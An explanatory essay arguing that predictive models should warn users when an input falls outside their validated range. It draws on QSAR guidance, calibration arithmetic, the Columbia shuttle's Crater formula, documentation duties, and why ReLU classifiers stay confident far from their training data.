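# Why Predictive Models Should Signal When They Leave Their Validated Range

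## Validated ranges and what it means to leave one

A predictive model is any formula or trained system that turns an input into an estimate of something not yet known. Examples include hospital risk scores, weather forecasting programs, bank credit formulas and software that detects pedestrians in camera images. These models return an answer for almost any input, including inputs unlike any they have been tested on. A formula for adult body weight, for example, gives a weight for a toddler's height to as many decimal places as it does for an adult's.

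A model's validated range is the set of inputs and conditions of use for which someone has measured its error and found it acceptable. A silent extrapolation is a prediction made outside this range without a warning. An out-of-range signal is a warning attached to a prediction, telling the user that the model's tested reliability does not cover that case.

### Fitting, testing and the reach of a test

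Suppose an estate agent wants a formula for the sale price of flats in her city. She has records of 500 sales, each with floor area, number of rooms and price. She sets 100 aside and fits the formula to the other 400, using a computer to search for the amount per square metre and the amount per room that bring the formula's prices as close as possible to what buyers paid. Then she runs the formula on the 100 sales and compares its prices with the actual ones. Modellers call the 400 sales the training set and the 100 the test set.

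She keeps them apart because a flexible formula can reproduce the sale prices it was trained on, including chance variation, and still price new flats badly. If test cases leak into a model's development, its measured accuracy on new cases will very likely be too high, according to the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for regulators who judge computer predictions about chemicals.

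Suppose the formula misses by 4% on average across the 100 test sales. That figure is an estimate of the mean of |f(x) − y| / y over the population those sales came from, where x is a flat's features, y is its price and f(x) is the formula's answer. The estimate also applies to next year's sales, give or take sampling error, if they come from the same mix of flats and prices, but it may not if the mix is different. A difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift.

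The training range (the span of cases used to fit the model) can differ from the validated range, though the two nearly coincide when the test set is a random draw from the same records. Suppose the 400 training sales run from 30 to 120 square metres, while the 100 test sales all come from one new development with flats of 50 to 80. A flat of 110 square metres is then inside the training range but outside the validated range, because nobody has checked how well the formula prices flats like it. The validated range can also extend beyond the training range. A year later, the agent compares the formula with 60 new sales of 120 to 150 square metres and finds an error of 5%, which is good enough for her. Her validated range now includes flats larger than any in the training set, although she has not changed the coefficients and flats between 80 and 120 square metres are still unchecked. The OECD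 framework allows for this kind of extension. Good results on newly measured, similar substances can raise the reliability of a prediction even for a substance that formally lies outside the range the developers declared.

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) defines interpolation as prediction within the span of input values in the training set, and extrapolation as prediction beyond it. These models, called QSARs, predict what a chemical does from its structure. In one of the guidance's examples, a straight line relates the narcotic effect of five alcohols (ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol) to their molecular weight. Pentanol's weight falls between two of the five, so predicting its effect is interpolation. Methanol is lighter than all of them and octanol is heavier, so predicting the effect of either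 means extending the line beyond the data, where it may not hold. Silent extrapolation starts instead at the edge of the validated range, because the user has no evidence beyond that point that the model works.

### Four ways to leave the range

The simplest way to leave a validated range is for a single input value to fall outside its limits. The agent's formula was not fitted to any villa of 400 square metres, but it will still price one at the same rate per square metre as a studio. The OECD guidance reports that in a series of compounds called aldehydes, toxicity follows a simple relationship with how readily the compound dissolves in fat rather than water. The relationship fails for molecules with more than ten carbon atoms, because they act on the organism by another mechanism. Sometimes an out-of-range value is simply an error. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a tutorial for clinical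 laboratories, shows the blood panel farthest from a model's training data, with a sodium value of 83, a glucose value of 1,500 and other strange readings, and lists measurement error among the possible causes of such inputs.

A case can also combine familiar values in a way that no tested case did. The agent's records contain flats of 35 square metres and flats with six rooms, but no six-room flat of 35 square metres. Such a flat would pass a check on each value separately. The OECD guidance warns that limits set separately for each variable can enclose empty regions where nobody has shown the relationship to hold, and it gives an example from chemistry. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change the usual mechanism of toxicity to aquatic organisms, and simple esters act by the same mechanism. But a halogen on the carbon next to an ester's carbonyl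 group raises toxicity drastically, because this arrangement reacts with the organism's large molecules. A model built on halogenated chains and on esters would have data on each feature but not on the two together.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose interest rates double, or the city closes the nearest metro station. The flat still has 70 square metres and three rooms, so the formula still returns last year's price, but buyers now pay a fifth less. In statistical terms, the distribution of y given x has changed while the distribution of x has not.

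Inspecting the input cannot reveal that the relation has changed. A detector is a procedure that scores how unlike the validated range an input is, a task called out-of-distribution detection in machine learning. Any detector that uses only x gives the same score before and after the station closes, because x is the same. To notice the change, someone needs either outcomes, such as later sale prices of flats, or knowledge from outside the model, such as news about the station. Outcomes are available only later, and in some uses not at all.

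Finally, people put models to uses for which nobody tested them. The agent's colleague might multiply the formula's price by a constant to set rents, or an insurer might use the formula to estimate rebuilding costs. The textbook chapter *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a model that flags whether software can accurately isolate human breast cancer cells in an image. The model would also produce predictions for images of stomach cells, but they probably wouldn't be applicable. A subtler change of use can occur with models that predict how long a chemical takes to undergo primary degradation, the loss of the original compound. The 2023 OECD framework calls their output unfit for assessing ultimate degradation, or complete breakdown. The chemical may be well within the range of the training data, but the regulator needs to know about a process the model wasn't built to predict.

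### Confidence and calibration

Many models output a measure of confidence with each prediction, either a probability, such as an 80% chance of disease, or an interval, such as a price between 280,000 and 320,000 euros. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its predictions prove right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

A model that is well calibrated for one population can be poorly calibrated for another. A hypothetical diagnostic model assigns an 80% chance of disease to 200 patients, and 160 of them turn out to have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this test. But 95 of the 100 patients under sixty are ill, compared with 65 of the 100 older patients. The 80% figure was too low for the younger group and too high for the older one, and the errors cancelled out. If the model is then used in a clinic that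 treats only older people, 65% of the patients it assigns an 80% chance will be ill, even though the rate of disease among older patients has not changed.

How common the disease is also matters. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is four times as common among the ill as among the well. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, the odds of illness given the pattern are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. In a general practice where one patient in ten is ill, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the pattern multiplies them by four to give 4 to 9, or about 31%. A model fitted in the hospital gives 80% in both places because the symptoms are the same. Here too, the relation between input and outcome has changed, and nothing in the individual patient's record shows it.

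The textbook chapter on trust fits a linear model to the number of passengers entering Chicago's Clark and Lake station each day from January 2001 to mid-August 2016, then tests it on the following two weeks. On a scale where an ordinary weekday is about 21, the typical error is 0.865, and the true count falls within the model's 95% interval on all six test days printed in the chapter. The chapter then applies the same model to data from June 2020, during the pandemic. For June 1 the model predicts 20.1, with an interval from 15.9 to 24.3, but the true value was 0.002. Over the two weeks tested in June 2020, the typical error is 17.2, and the true counts on all six printed days fall outside their intervals, which are about as wide as they were in 2016.

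The model's main inputs, earlier passenger counts at a number of stations, had also shifted, so a changed relation between inputs and outcome does not explain all of this. The chapter's own distance check places the June days farther from the centre of the training data than over 99% of the training days. A detector would have flagged these days. Intervals of this type widen as inputs move away from the training data, but here they widened far too little to give a warning on their own.

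Low confidence is different from being out of range. A model that gives a patient a 51% chance of infection may be perfectly calibrated, even though that estimate is of little use. An out-of-range signal warns that no testing supports the model's estimate, whether it is 51% or 99%.

### Two fields that ask for a declared range

In chemistry, this requirement dates to November 2004, when OECD member countries agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR when a regulator considers it. The third is "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) explain in a note that these models simplify, so they can make reliable predictions only for certain types of structure, property and mechanism. The 2007 guidance defines the applicability domain as the space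 of chemical structures and responses in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". It sets no absolute boundary. A tighter domain makes the predictions inside it more reliable but leaves more chemicals without a prediction.

An applicability domain defined this way can fall short of a validated range, because the guidance accepts an analysis of the training set as a minimum, and the range of the training data does not measure the model's error. The 2023 framework narrows this gap by asking developers to measure a model's performance within the domain they declare. It also applies the check to each prediction rather than to the model as a whole, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. If a substance clearly lies outside the domain, regulators should drop the prediction unless someone justifies keeping it, for instance because no experiment is technically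 possible and they still need a value to make a decision. A prediction within the domain can also be wrong, because a chemical can satisfy every limit and still act by a mechanism that the model does not capture.

The standard SAE J3016, as reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines an automated driving system's operational design domain as the operating conditions under which it is "specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives as one example a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A draft United Nations technical regulation for automated driving also emphasises defining this domain, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

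"Designed" is a weaker word than "validated", because engineers can design a car for rain without measuring how it brakes in rain. *Defining the operating environment*, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, addresses this by requiring evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions. If developers cannot produce enough evidence, they may have to restrict the conditions further. The guidance also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

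Other predictive models need the same provisions. Abstention means withholding a prediction instead of giving an unreliable one. The fallback is what happens next: a person takes over, a simpler model makes the prediction, the machine stops safely, or someone takes another measurement. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives a prediction, so it falls as the system abstains more often. In a simulated example from the chapter on trust, withholding every prediction whose probability lies within 15 percentage points of an even chance leaves 41 of 50 cases with a prediction, a coverage of 82%. The chapter notes that even a perfectly accurate model would be of little use if it gave predictions for only 2% of the samples it received.

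## Why an unflagged prediction misstates its own certainty

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a block of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to estimate the damage to the wing's heat shield while the shuttle was in orbit. For the ceramic tiles that covered the wing's underside, they used a formula called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the shuttle, printed it in chapter 6 of its report:

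p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρₚ^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is how deep the debris penetrates the tile. L, d and ρₚ are the debris's length, diameter and density, and V is the perpendicular part of its velocity. V₀ is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density.

The equation dates from 1966, when engineers on the Apollo programme wanted to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and its usual job was to judge, on the day of a launch, whether ice falling from the tank could do harm. They had checked it by dropping ice and firing small pieces of foam at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger debris, because nobody believed that larger debris could ever hit the shuttle. The Board set the limits of these checks beside the Columbia case:

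| Quantity | Validated limits | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter, d | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of debris | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile, but volume is not an input to the formula. Of the four inputs in the table, the foam exceeded the limit only for diameter. The limits also allow projectiles larger than any the engineers had fired at a tile. A cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long meets all four limits, but its volume is about 126 cubic inches, roughly forty times that of the largest test projectile.

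With everything else constant, including L/d, the equation reduces to p = k · d, where k is a fixed number. It therefore predicts that debris 6 inches across will make a hole three times as deep as debris 2 inches across. The larger piece has 27 times the volume, and so 27 times the energy at the same speed. Nobody had tested whether the depth of the hole in a real tile stays proportional to diameter over such a range. The formula has a threshold for speed, V₀, but none for size, so it returns a depth in inches for a block of foam just as it does for a sliver of ice.

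### What the engineers made of the answer

The engineer who ran Crater was certified to use it but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. If that was correct, the heat of re-entry would reach the aluminium airframe and might burn through it.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, discounted this result for two reasons. The formula leaves out the dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile, which would slow any projectile. In calibration tests, Crater had also predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers considered it conservative. But those tests used projectiles of 3 cubic inches or less. The direction of a model's error, like its size, has to be measured, and nobody had measured whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the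 damage from a piece 400 times larger. The team knew the prediction was outside the validated range but still discounted it partly because Crater had overestimated damage within that range.

The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, for which engineers had a similar algorithm. They had calibrated it in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, to help designers decide how thick the panels should be. The team's analysis with this algorithm indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and in one scenario the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts concluded that an impact at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. According to the Board, some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did any other analysis of panel damage. Today reported that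 a Board member, asked during the later investigation, had found no record of NASA ever testing foam impacts on the panels.

The engineers using Crater did warn that it was out of range. On the morning of 24 January they briefed Don McCormack, who managed NASA's Mission Evaluation Room, and stressed that the formula was being applied to debris hundreds of times larger than the standard in its database. Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report reproduces one of their slides. According to its title, the test data indicate "conservatism". Its last lines describe the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and give the volumes as 1,920 cubic inches for the debris (the team's estimate at the time) and 3 for the test.

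An hour later McCormack summarised the 40-minute briefing for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, in about three minutes and without the slides. He described Crater as the engineers' official evaluation tool and told the managers that the analysis showed no potential for a burn-through. He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle, but in the transcript he does not mention that the formula was being used outside its tested range. The Board also found that nobody ever fully presented the assumptions behind the leading-edge estimate, even to the Mission Evaluation Room.

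Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The breach was in the wing's leading edge. To test whether foam could have caused it, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block at 777 feet per second at a panel from another shuttle. The block made a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later called NASA's existing damage tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris impacts.

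The Crater case shows how a conclusion reached far outside the tests can come to look like any other engineering result after a few conversations. A better warning label on Crater might not have saved the crew, however. Crater applied to the tiles, and the part that failed was a panel. Managers had also told one another that the strike posed no safety problem before any analysis began. And the Board found, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduces, that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both the tiles and the panels.

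### The argument

The general argument against silent extrapolation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use a prediction take it to carry the reliability that the model showed in tests.
2. Outside the validated range, nobody has established how reliable the model is.
3. Without an out-of-range signal, a prediction from outside the range looks the same as one from inside.
4. Therefore an unmarked prediction from outside the range conveys a certainty that nobody has established.

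People rely on the test record because they usually have no other evidence of a model's accuracy. An estimated price for a flat is useful only to someone who knows roughly how far such estimates tend to miss. A sceptical user could refuse to assume that any prediction is as accurate as the record suggests, but she would then have no reason to consult the model. Even the Columbia engineers, who distrusted the raw number, used the test record to decide whether it was too high or too low.

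By definition, nobody has established how reliable a model is outside its validated range. This does not mean that its reliability there is low. A prediction from outside the range may be exactly right, and the argument is only against the confidence attached to it.

Whether predictions inside and outside the validated range look alike depends on how a system presents its results. Crater gives a figure in inches and a pricing formula gives one in euros, whether or not the inputs fall within that range. The argument would not apply to a model that also printed an interval and widened it sharply for unfamiliar inputs. But the intervals in the Chicago passenger forecast barely widened for June 2020, and many learned models still report high confidence for inputs far from their data.

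A made-up example shows how large the misstatement can be. Suppose an app identifies plants from photographs. Its developers tested it on wild plants in Europe, where it was right 95% of the time, and the app prints "95% accurate" under every answer. One photograph in ten now comes from a garden full of tropical species, which the developers never tested, and on these the app is right 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 photographs:

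- 900 show European plants, and the app names 855 of them correctly;
- 100 show tropical plants, and it names 60 of them correctly.

In total it is right 915 times, or 91.5% of the time, which is 3.5 percentage points below the advertised 95%. A customer might dismiss a gap that small, but the figure under the answer is right only for European plants. It overstates the accuracy for tropical plants by 35 points. The tropical photographs make up a tenth of the total and produce 40 of the 85 mistakes.

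Printing the true average instead would not help much. The app would print 91.5% for every plant, which is 3.5 points too low for European plants and still 31.5 points too high for tropical ones. Suppose a customer will pay a botanist for a second opinion whenever the risk of a mistake is above 20%. She should pay for every tropical plant, where the risk is 40%, and for no European plant, where it is 5%. If she went by the average risk of 8.5%, she would never pay.

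In practice, nobody knows the 60% figure. If the developers had measured it, they could print it. To mark the tropical answers honestly, they would therefore have to state that the 95% figure does not apply and that they have no figure to replace it. This is less informative than a corrected probability, but it is enough to make the customer ask a botanist.

### Whether a model can misstate anything

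One might object that only a person can misstate something, and a formula is not a person. Philosophers generally treat assertion as an act that comes with obligations. Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and Asserting* (1996) argues for a single rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. A person who breaks the rule can be criticized for it. Crater cannot know how deep a hole is, and it would be odd to criticize an equation. On this view, Crater asserted nothing about the foam, so it cannot have claimed too much.

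This may be true, but the argument above depends on users drawing conclusions from outputs, not on the formula asserting anything, and people draw false conclusions from many things that make no claims. A driver whose fuel gauge has stuck at half will run out of petrol while believing she has plenty. Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished the meaning of words from natural meaning, as when spots mean measles. Natural meaning requires no speaker, but what is meant must be true, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles.

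A stuck gauge looks the same as a working one, but its reading no longer changes with the level in the tank. A prediction from outside the validated range may likewise look normal but be unrelated to the outcome, and nobody has checked whether it is.

Every model also has people around it who do make assertions. McCormack told the managers that the analysis showed no potential for a burn-through. The company behind the plant app chose to print an accuracy figure under each answer, and it is reasonable to ask whether it had grounds for that figure when the picture showed an orchid. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) propose a category between human speech and instrument readings, which they call quasi-testimony. They allow that devices can testify in this limited sense under some conditions. They also note that, unlike human testimony, a machine's output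 is tied to the contexts for which people programmed it. A European botanist shown an orchid can say that orchids are not her subject, but the app will produce a name unless somebody has built in an alternative.

The objection does establish that responsibility lies with the people who design the output and the people who pass it on. The phrase "the model misrepresents its certainty" is shorthand for saying that those people misrepresent it. The objection also limits the argument to predictions that come with a claim about their accuracy or a record of tests. A textbook equation printed with neither doesn't mislead readers about its reliability, because they have been given no reason to assume it is reliable.

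The objection is weakest when the output includes a confidence figure. For photographs of tropical plants, the app's stated confidence is 95%, but only 60% of its identifications are correct. We can show this 35-point error by counting correct identifications, without deciding who made the claim.

### Whether reading the documentation is enough

Developers often publish the limits of their models and might then regard the rest as the user's job. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2019) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model. The card describes intended and out-of-scope uses and reports measured performance under different conditions and for different groups of people.

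The European Union's AI Act makes a similar idea a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy for which it has been tested and validated, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data.

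These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

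Documentation of this kind describes a model in general, so the user has to compare her own case with it. With Crater the comparison takes a few seconds, because 6 inches is plainly more than 2, but with the plant app it is much harder. The developers might note on its card that they tested it on wild European species, but a customer who could tell whether her plant was one would already know part of what she needed the app for. If a model takes hundreds of inputs, no one can tell from a document whether the tests covered a given combination of them. A computer, however, can make some version of the comparison for every prediction.

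Predictions also get separated from the documents that state their limits. NASA still had Crater's manual, the person who ran the formula had formal training in it, the team knew that the foam was far larger than the test debris, and the limits were on the slide. But the managers received only the conclusion. The Board observed that information generally becomes shorter and simpler as it moves up an organisation, and that weak signals can drop out altogether.

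Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues describe in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* how the accident report led the agency to write a standard for developing, documenting and operating models. NASA (2024) still cites the Board's findings in the foreword to the current edition. One of the standard's listed purposes is to ensure that violations of a model's limits of operation are "apparent to decision makers", with a summary of the limits within easy reach. Decision makers can then see both the model's general limits and when a particular result violates them.

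Article 13 opens by requiring that a system be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it does not mention marks on individual predictions. A lawyer could argue that unmarked output from outside the tested conditions fails this requirement, but the text doesn't settle the matter. Instructions that satisfy the article also may not reach the employee who looks at the screen.

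Documentation is still necessary, because software can check an input against the limits only if someone has worked them out and recorded them. Sometimes it is also enough. A specialist who runs a simple formula herself, knows its limits by heart and uses the answer only for her own work gains little from a warning. A user who ignores a clearly published limit also shares the blame for what follows. But neither the documentation nor the user's share of the blame helps people who receive the number second-hand.

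### Whether almost every input lies outside the range

Machine learning researchers object that if "outside the range" means outside the training data, modern models are outside it almost all the time and still work.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a common geometric definition, in which a model interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates otherwise. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. In general, a point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Every number that describes an input adds a dimension. A flat described by its floor area and number of rooms is a point in two dimensions, and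 a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in 150,528.

The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions, this threshold is already about 11 trillion points. The training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million pictures with 150,528 dimensions each.

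Real photographs are not scattered evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested ImageNet pictures. They ran the pictures through a trained neural network that condenses each one to 512 numbers, and chose some of these numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures lay in the convex hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

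They conclude that current models are extrapolating. They add that, because some of these models outperform people, extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model will do on new data.

The result is sound, but it concerns the hull of the training data, while a validated range depends on testing. The good performance cited in the paper was measured on test sets, and by the paper's count nearly all the test pictures lie outside the hull. The test error therefore measures how well the model does outside the hull, at least for pictures from the same source. The developers have no evidence for pictures from a different source, whatever the test score.

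Whether a new point lies inside the hull of the training data can matter very little. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle, and a new point falls on the circle between two of them. It has close neighbours on both sides, and most people would call predicting its value interpolation. But the hull of the training points is a polygon with 1,000 straight sides, and the new point lies outside it by at most five millionths of the radius. The prediction is therefore geometrically an extrapolation, even though there are only two dimensions and the data are excellent.

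*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), a published reply, notes that images have very many pixels but often occupy a space with far fewer dimensions, called the intrinsic manifold. Most random grids of coloured pixels look like static, and only a small fraction are recognisable photographs. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this point. They showed that even when all the data lie along a single curve, the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve. The two positions are compatible because photographs can lie close together along a curved surface, as the points on the circle do, and still fall outside one another's hull.

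The paper rules out the simple approach of warning users whenever an input falls outside the hull of the training data. Such a system would flag nearly every photograph, and users would soon ignore its warnings. Simple numerical limits make sense when a model has only a handful of inputs, as in Crater or the OECD's line through five alcohols.

For images, developers have to describe the range through the conditions of the test, such as the region, the season and the type of camera, and these conditions often lack exact limits. If the plant app was tested in daylight and a customer takes a picture at dusk, whether her picture falls inside the range depends on how much dusk matters, which is partly a judgement and partly something to measure. The argument about silent extrapolation depends on how clear this boundary is, so it is strong for the orchid and weak for the picture at dusk.

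### Whether it matters if models work well outside their range

Many predictions from outside a tested range are accurate. When the estate agent in the earlier example checked her formula on flats larger than any in her records, its error rose only from 4% to 5%. If her software had refused to price those flats, or attached many warnings to their prices, she would have lost good estimates for no benefit.

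In May 2003, investigators of the Columbia accident fired pieces of foam at tiles on a landing-gear door at 717 to 827 feet per second. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the foam left only small craters and streaks. These five initial tests didn't cover every place the foam might have hit. But they suggest that the Crater model greatly overestimated the damage when it predicted damage through the full depth of the tile, and that the engineers who discounted this prediction were right about the tiles.

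The same kind of reasoning failed at the leading edge. An algorithm again gave an alarming result, predicting penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the engineers again discounted it, arguing that the wing could withstand foam strikes at up to 21 degrees. In the later test, the foam that broke the panel struck at 25.1 degrees, including about three degrees to account for the spin of the original piece. That is steeper than 21 degrees, so the test doesn't directly refute the engineers' figure. The Board still took the result as clear proof that a strike like Columbia's could seriously breach the wing.

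The team had made two judgements outside its tested range in the same week, both in the same direction. One was probably right and the other was fatally wrong, but no one could have told which from the numbers alone. Even when a prediction from outside the range later proves correct, its reliability was unmeasured at the time someone relied on it.

The objection would be stronger with a record showing that models usually hold up outside their validated range. A user would then have some reason to expect this one to hold up too, and calling its reliability unknown would be an exaggeration. But such a record is hard to find, because it would have to count the failures nobody noticed as well as the successes someone checked. It would also have to cover similar models, since a formula derived from well-tested physics can be expected to hold further outside that range than one fitted to measurements.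 Crater was largely fitted to measurements, and its leading constant, 0.0195, is empirical. The Board recommended that NASA develop physics-based models to replace the existing tools, and that it validate those as well.

The objection is right on one point, however. People can have good reasons to trust a prediction that no test has covered, such as knowledge of the mechanism, results from a related model or long experience with similar cases. "Nobody has established" should therefore mean only that no measurement of the model's error covers the case. There may still be other evidence for the prediction, so an out-of-range signal doesn't show that it is wrong. Discarding every marked prediction would waste many good ones, and needless warnings also do harm.

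When a prediction is flagged as outside the model's validated range, readers should ask what other evidence supports it. The Debris Assessment Team had a good answer for the tiles, because the formula ignored their dense lower layer. For the leading-edge panels, the team had only the argument that foam is lighter than ice.

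## Why models stay confident far from their data

Most classifiers, the models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, do not reliably report low confidence when an input is unlike their data. If they did, low confidence would mark their extrapolations. The plant app, for example, would give a daisy 95% and an orchid a figure close to a blind guess. Confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs partly because of the arithmetic that turns a classifier's internal scores into probabilities, and partly because of the shape of the functions that produce the scores.

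### From scores to probabilities

A classifier first computes a score for each class on its list. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by their sum. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

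Because of the division, the probabilities always add up to 1, even when no class on the list fits the input. Suppose the plant app had only three classes (daisy, poppy and nettle) and someone photographed a bicycle. The scores might be −6 for daisy, −8 for poppy and −9 for nettle, which softmax turns into 84%, 11% and 4%. A photograph of a real daisy with scores of 9, 7 and 6 would get the same percentages. Each score is 15 higher, but softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which are the same. The 84% therefore means "if this is one of the three, it is probably a daisy", but the app shows only "daisy, 84%".

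With two classes there is a single gap, g, and the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). A gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If the scores change linearly with the input, and we ignore constant offsets, an input five times as far from zero in the same direction has a gap of 10, which gives 99.995%. The stated risk of error has fallen from 12% to about 1 in 22,000, although the input has only become more extreme.

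Training does little to prevent high confidence far from the data. It usually adjusts a network to raise the softmax probability of the correct class on each training example. For inputs like those examples, the softmax output can be a reasonable estimate of the chance of each class. But where there are no examples, nothing penalises the network for assigning a high probability.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

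In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of neural networks nearly always behaves like the two-class example above. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets and applies this function to the results.

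The graph of a single unit of this kind is a straight line with one bend, where the output switches from zero to positive. The network combines such units, so its scores are linear wherever no unit switches. If the input is a single number, the graph of each score is a chain of straight segments, and the two end segments go on forever. With more inputs, the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, some of which extend to infinity, and the scores are linear within each region.

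The theorem describes what happens when someone takes an input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α. Its condition is that within each region, no two classes have identical weights on the inputs. If this holds, then for almost every x the probability of one of the classes approaches 100% as α grows. The proof has three steps:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line from zero through x must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
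2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the class's weights and a_k is its offset. The gap between the leading class k and any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l). The offsets stay fixed while the first part grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax turns a gap that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest slope, which lie in a vanishingly small share of all directions. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it in every outer region. The theorem covers the convolutional, residual and pooling layers common in image recognition.

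This result does not cover networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network to a standard size for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the scores of such a network stay bounded, so its confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. But the bound only rules out high confidence if it is small. A two-class network whose scores never differ by more than 10 can still report 99.995% confidence.

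The theorem also applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the result does not directly apply to images. It matters more for measurements with no natural upper limit. A clerk who enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies that input by 1,000. The straight-line argument also works when only one input grows, as long as that input's coefficient differs between classes in the last region.

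In experiments on image classifiers, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. When they forced the scaled values back into the permitted range of brightness, the networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the noise images.

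The problem is milder with untouched pictures. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.9% of its own test photographs and gave its top class an average probability of 94.9%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, that average was 80.0%, and on blurred noise it was 82.5%. An even split would give each class 10%. The network's confidence fell on unfamiliar pictures, but by much less than it should have.

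### Why rescaling and thresholds do not cure it

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every score by a constant T before applying softmax. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data they have set aside, and this can work well within the validated range. Far outside that range, it only increases the distance at which the model becomes overconfident. With T = 5, the gap of 10 from the earlier example becomes 2, and the confidence drops to 88%. But an input five times further out has a raw gap of 50, which scaling reduces to 10, so the confidence is 99.995% again.

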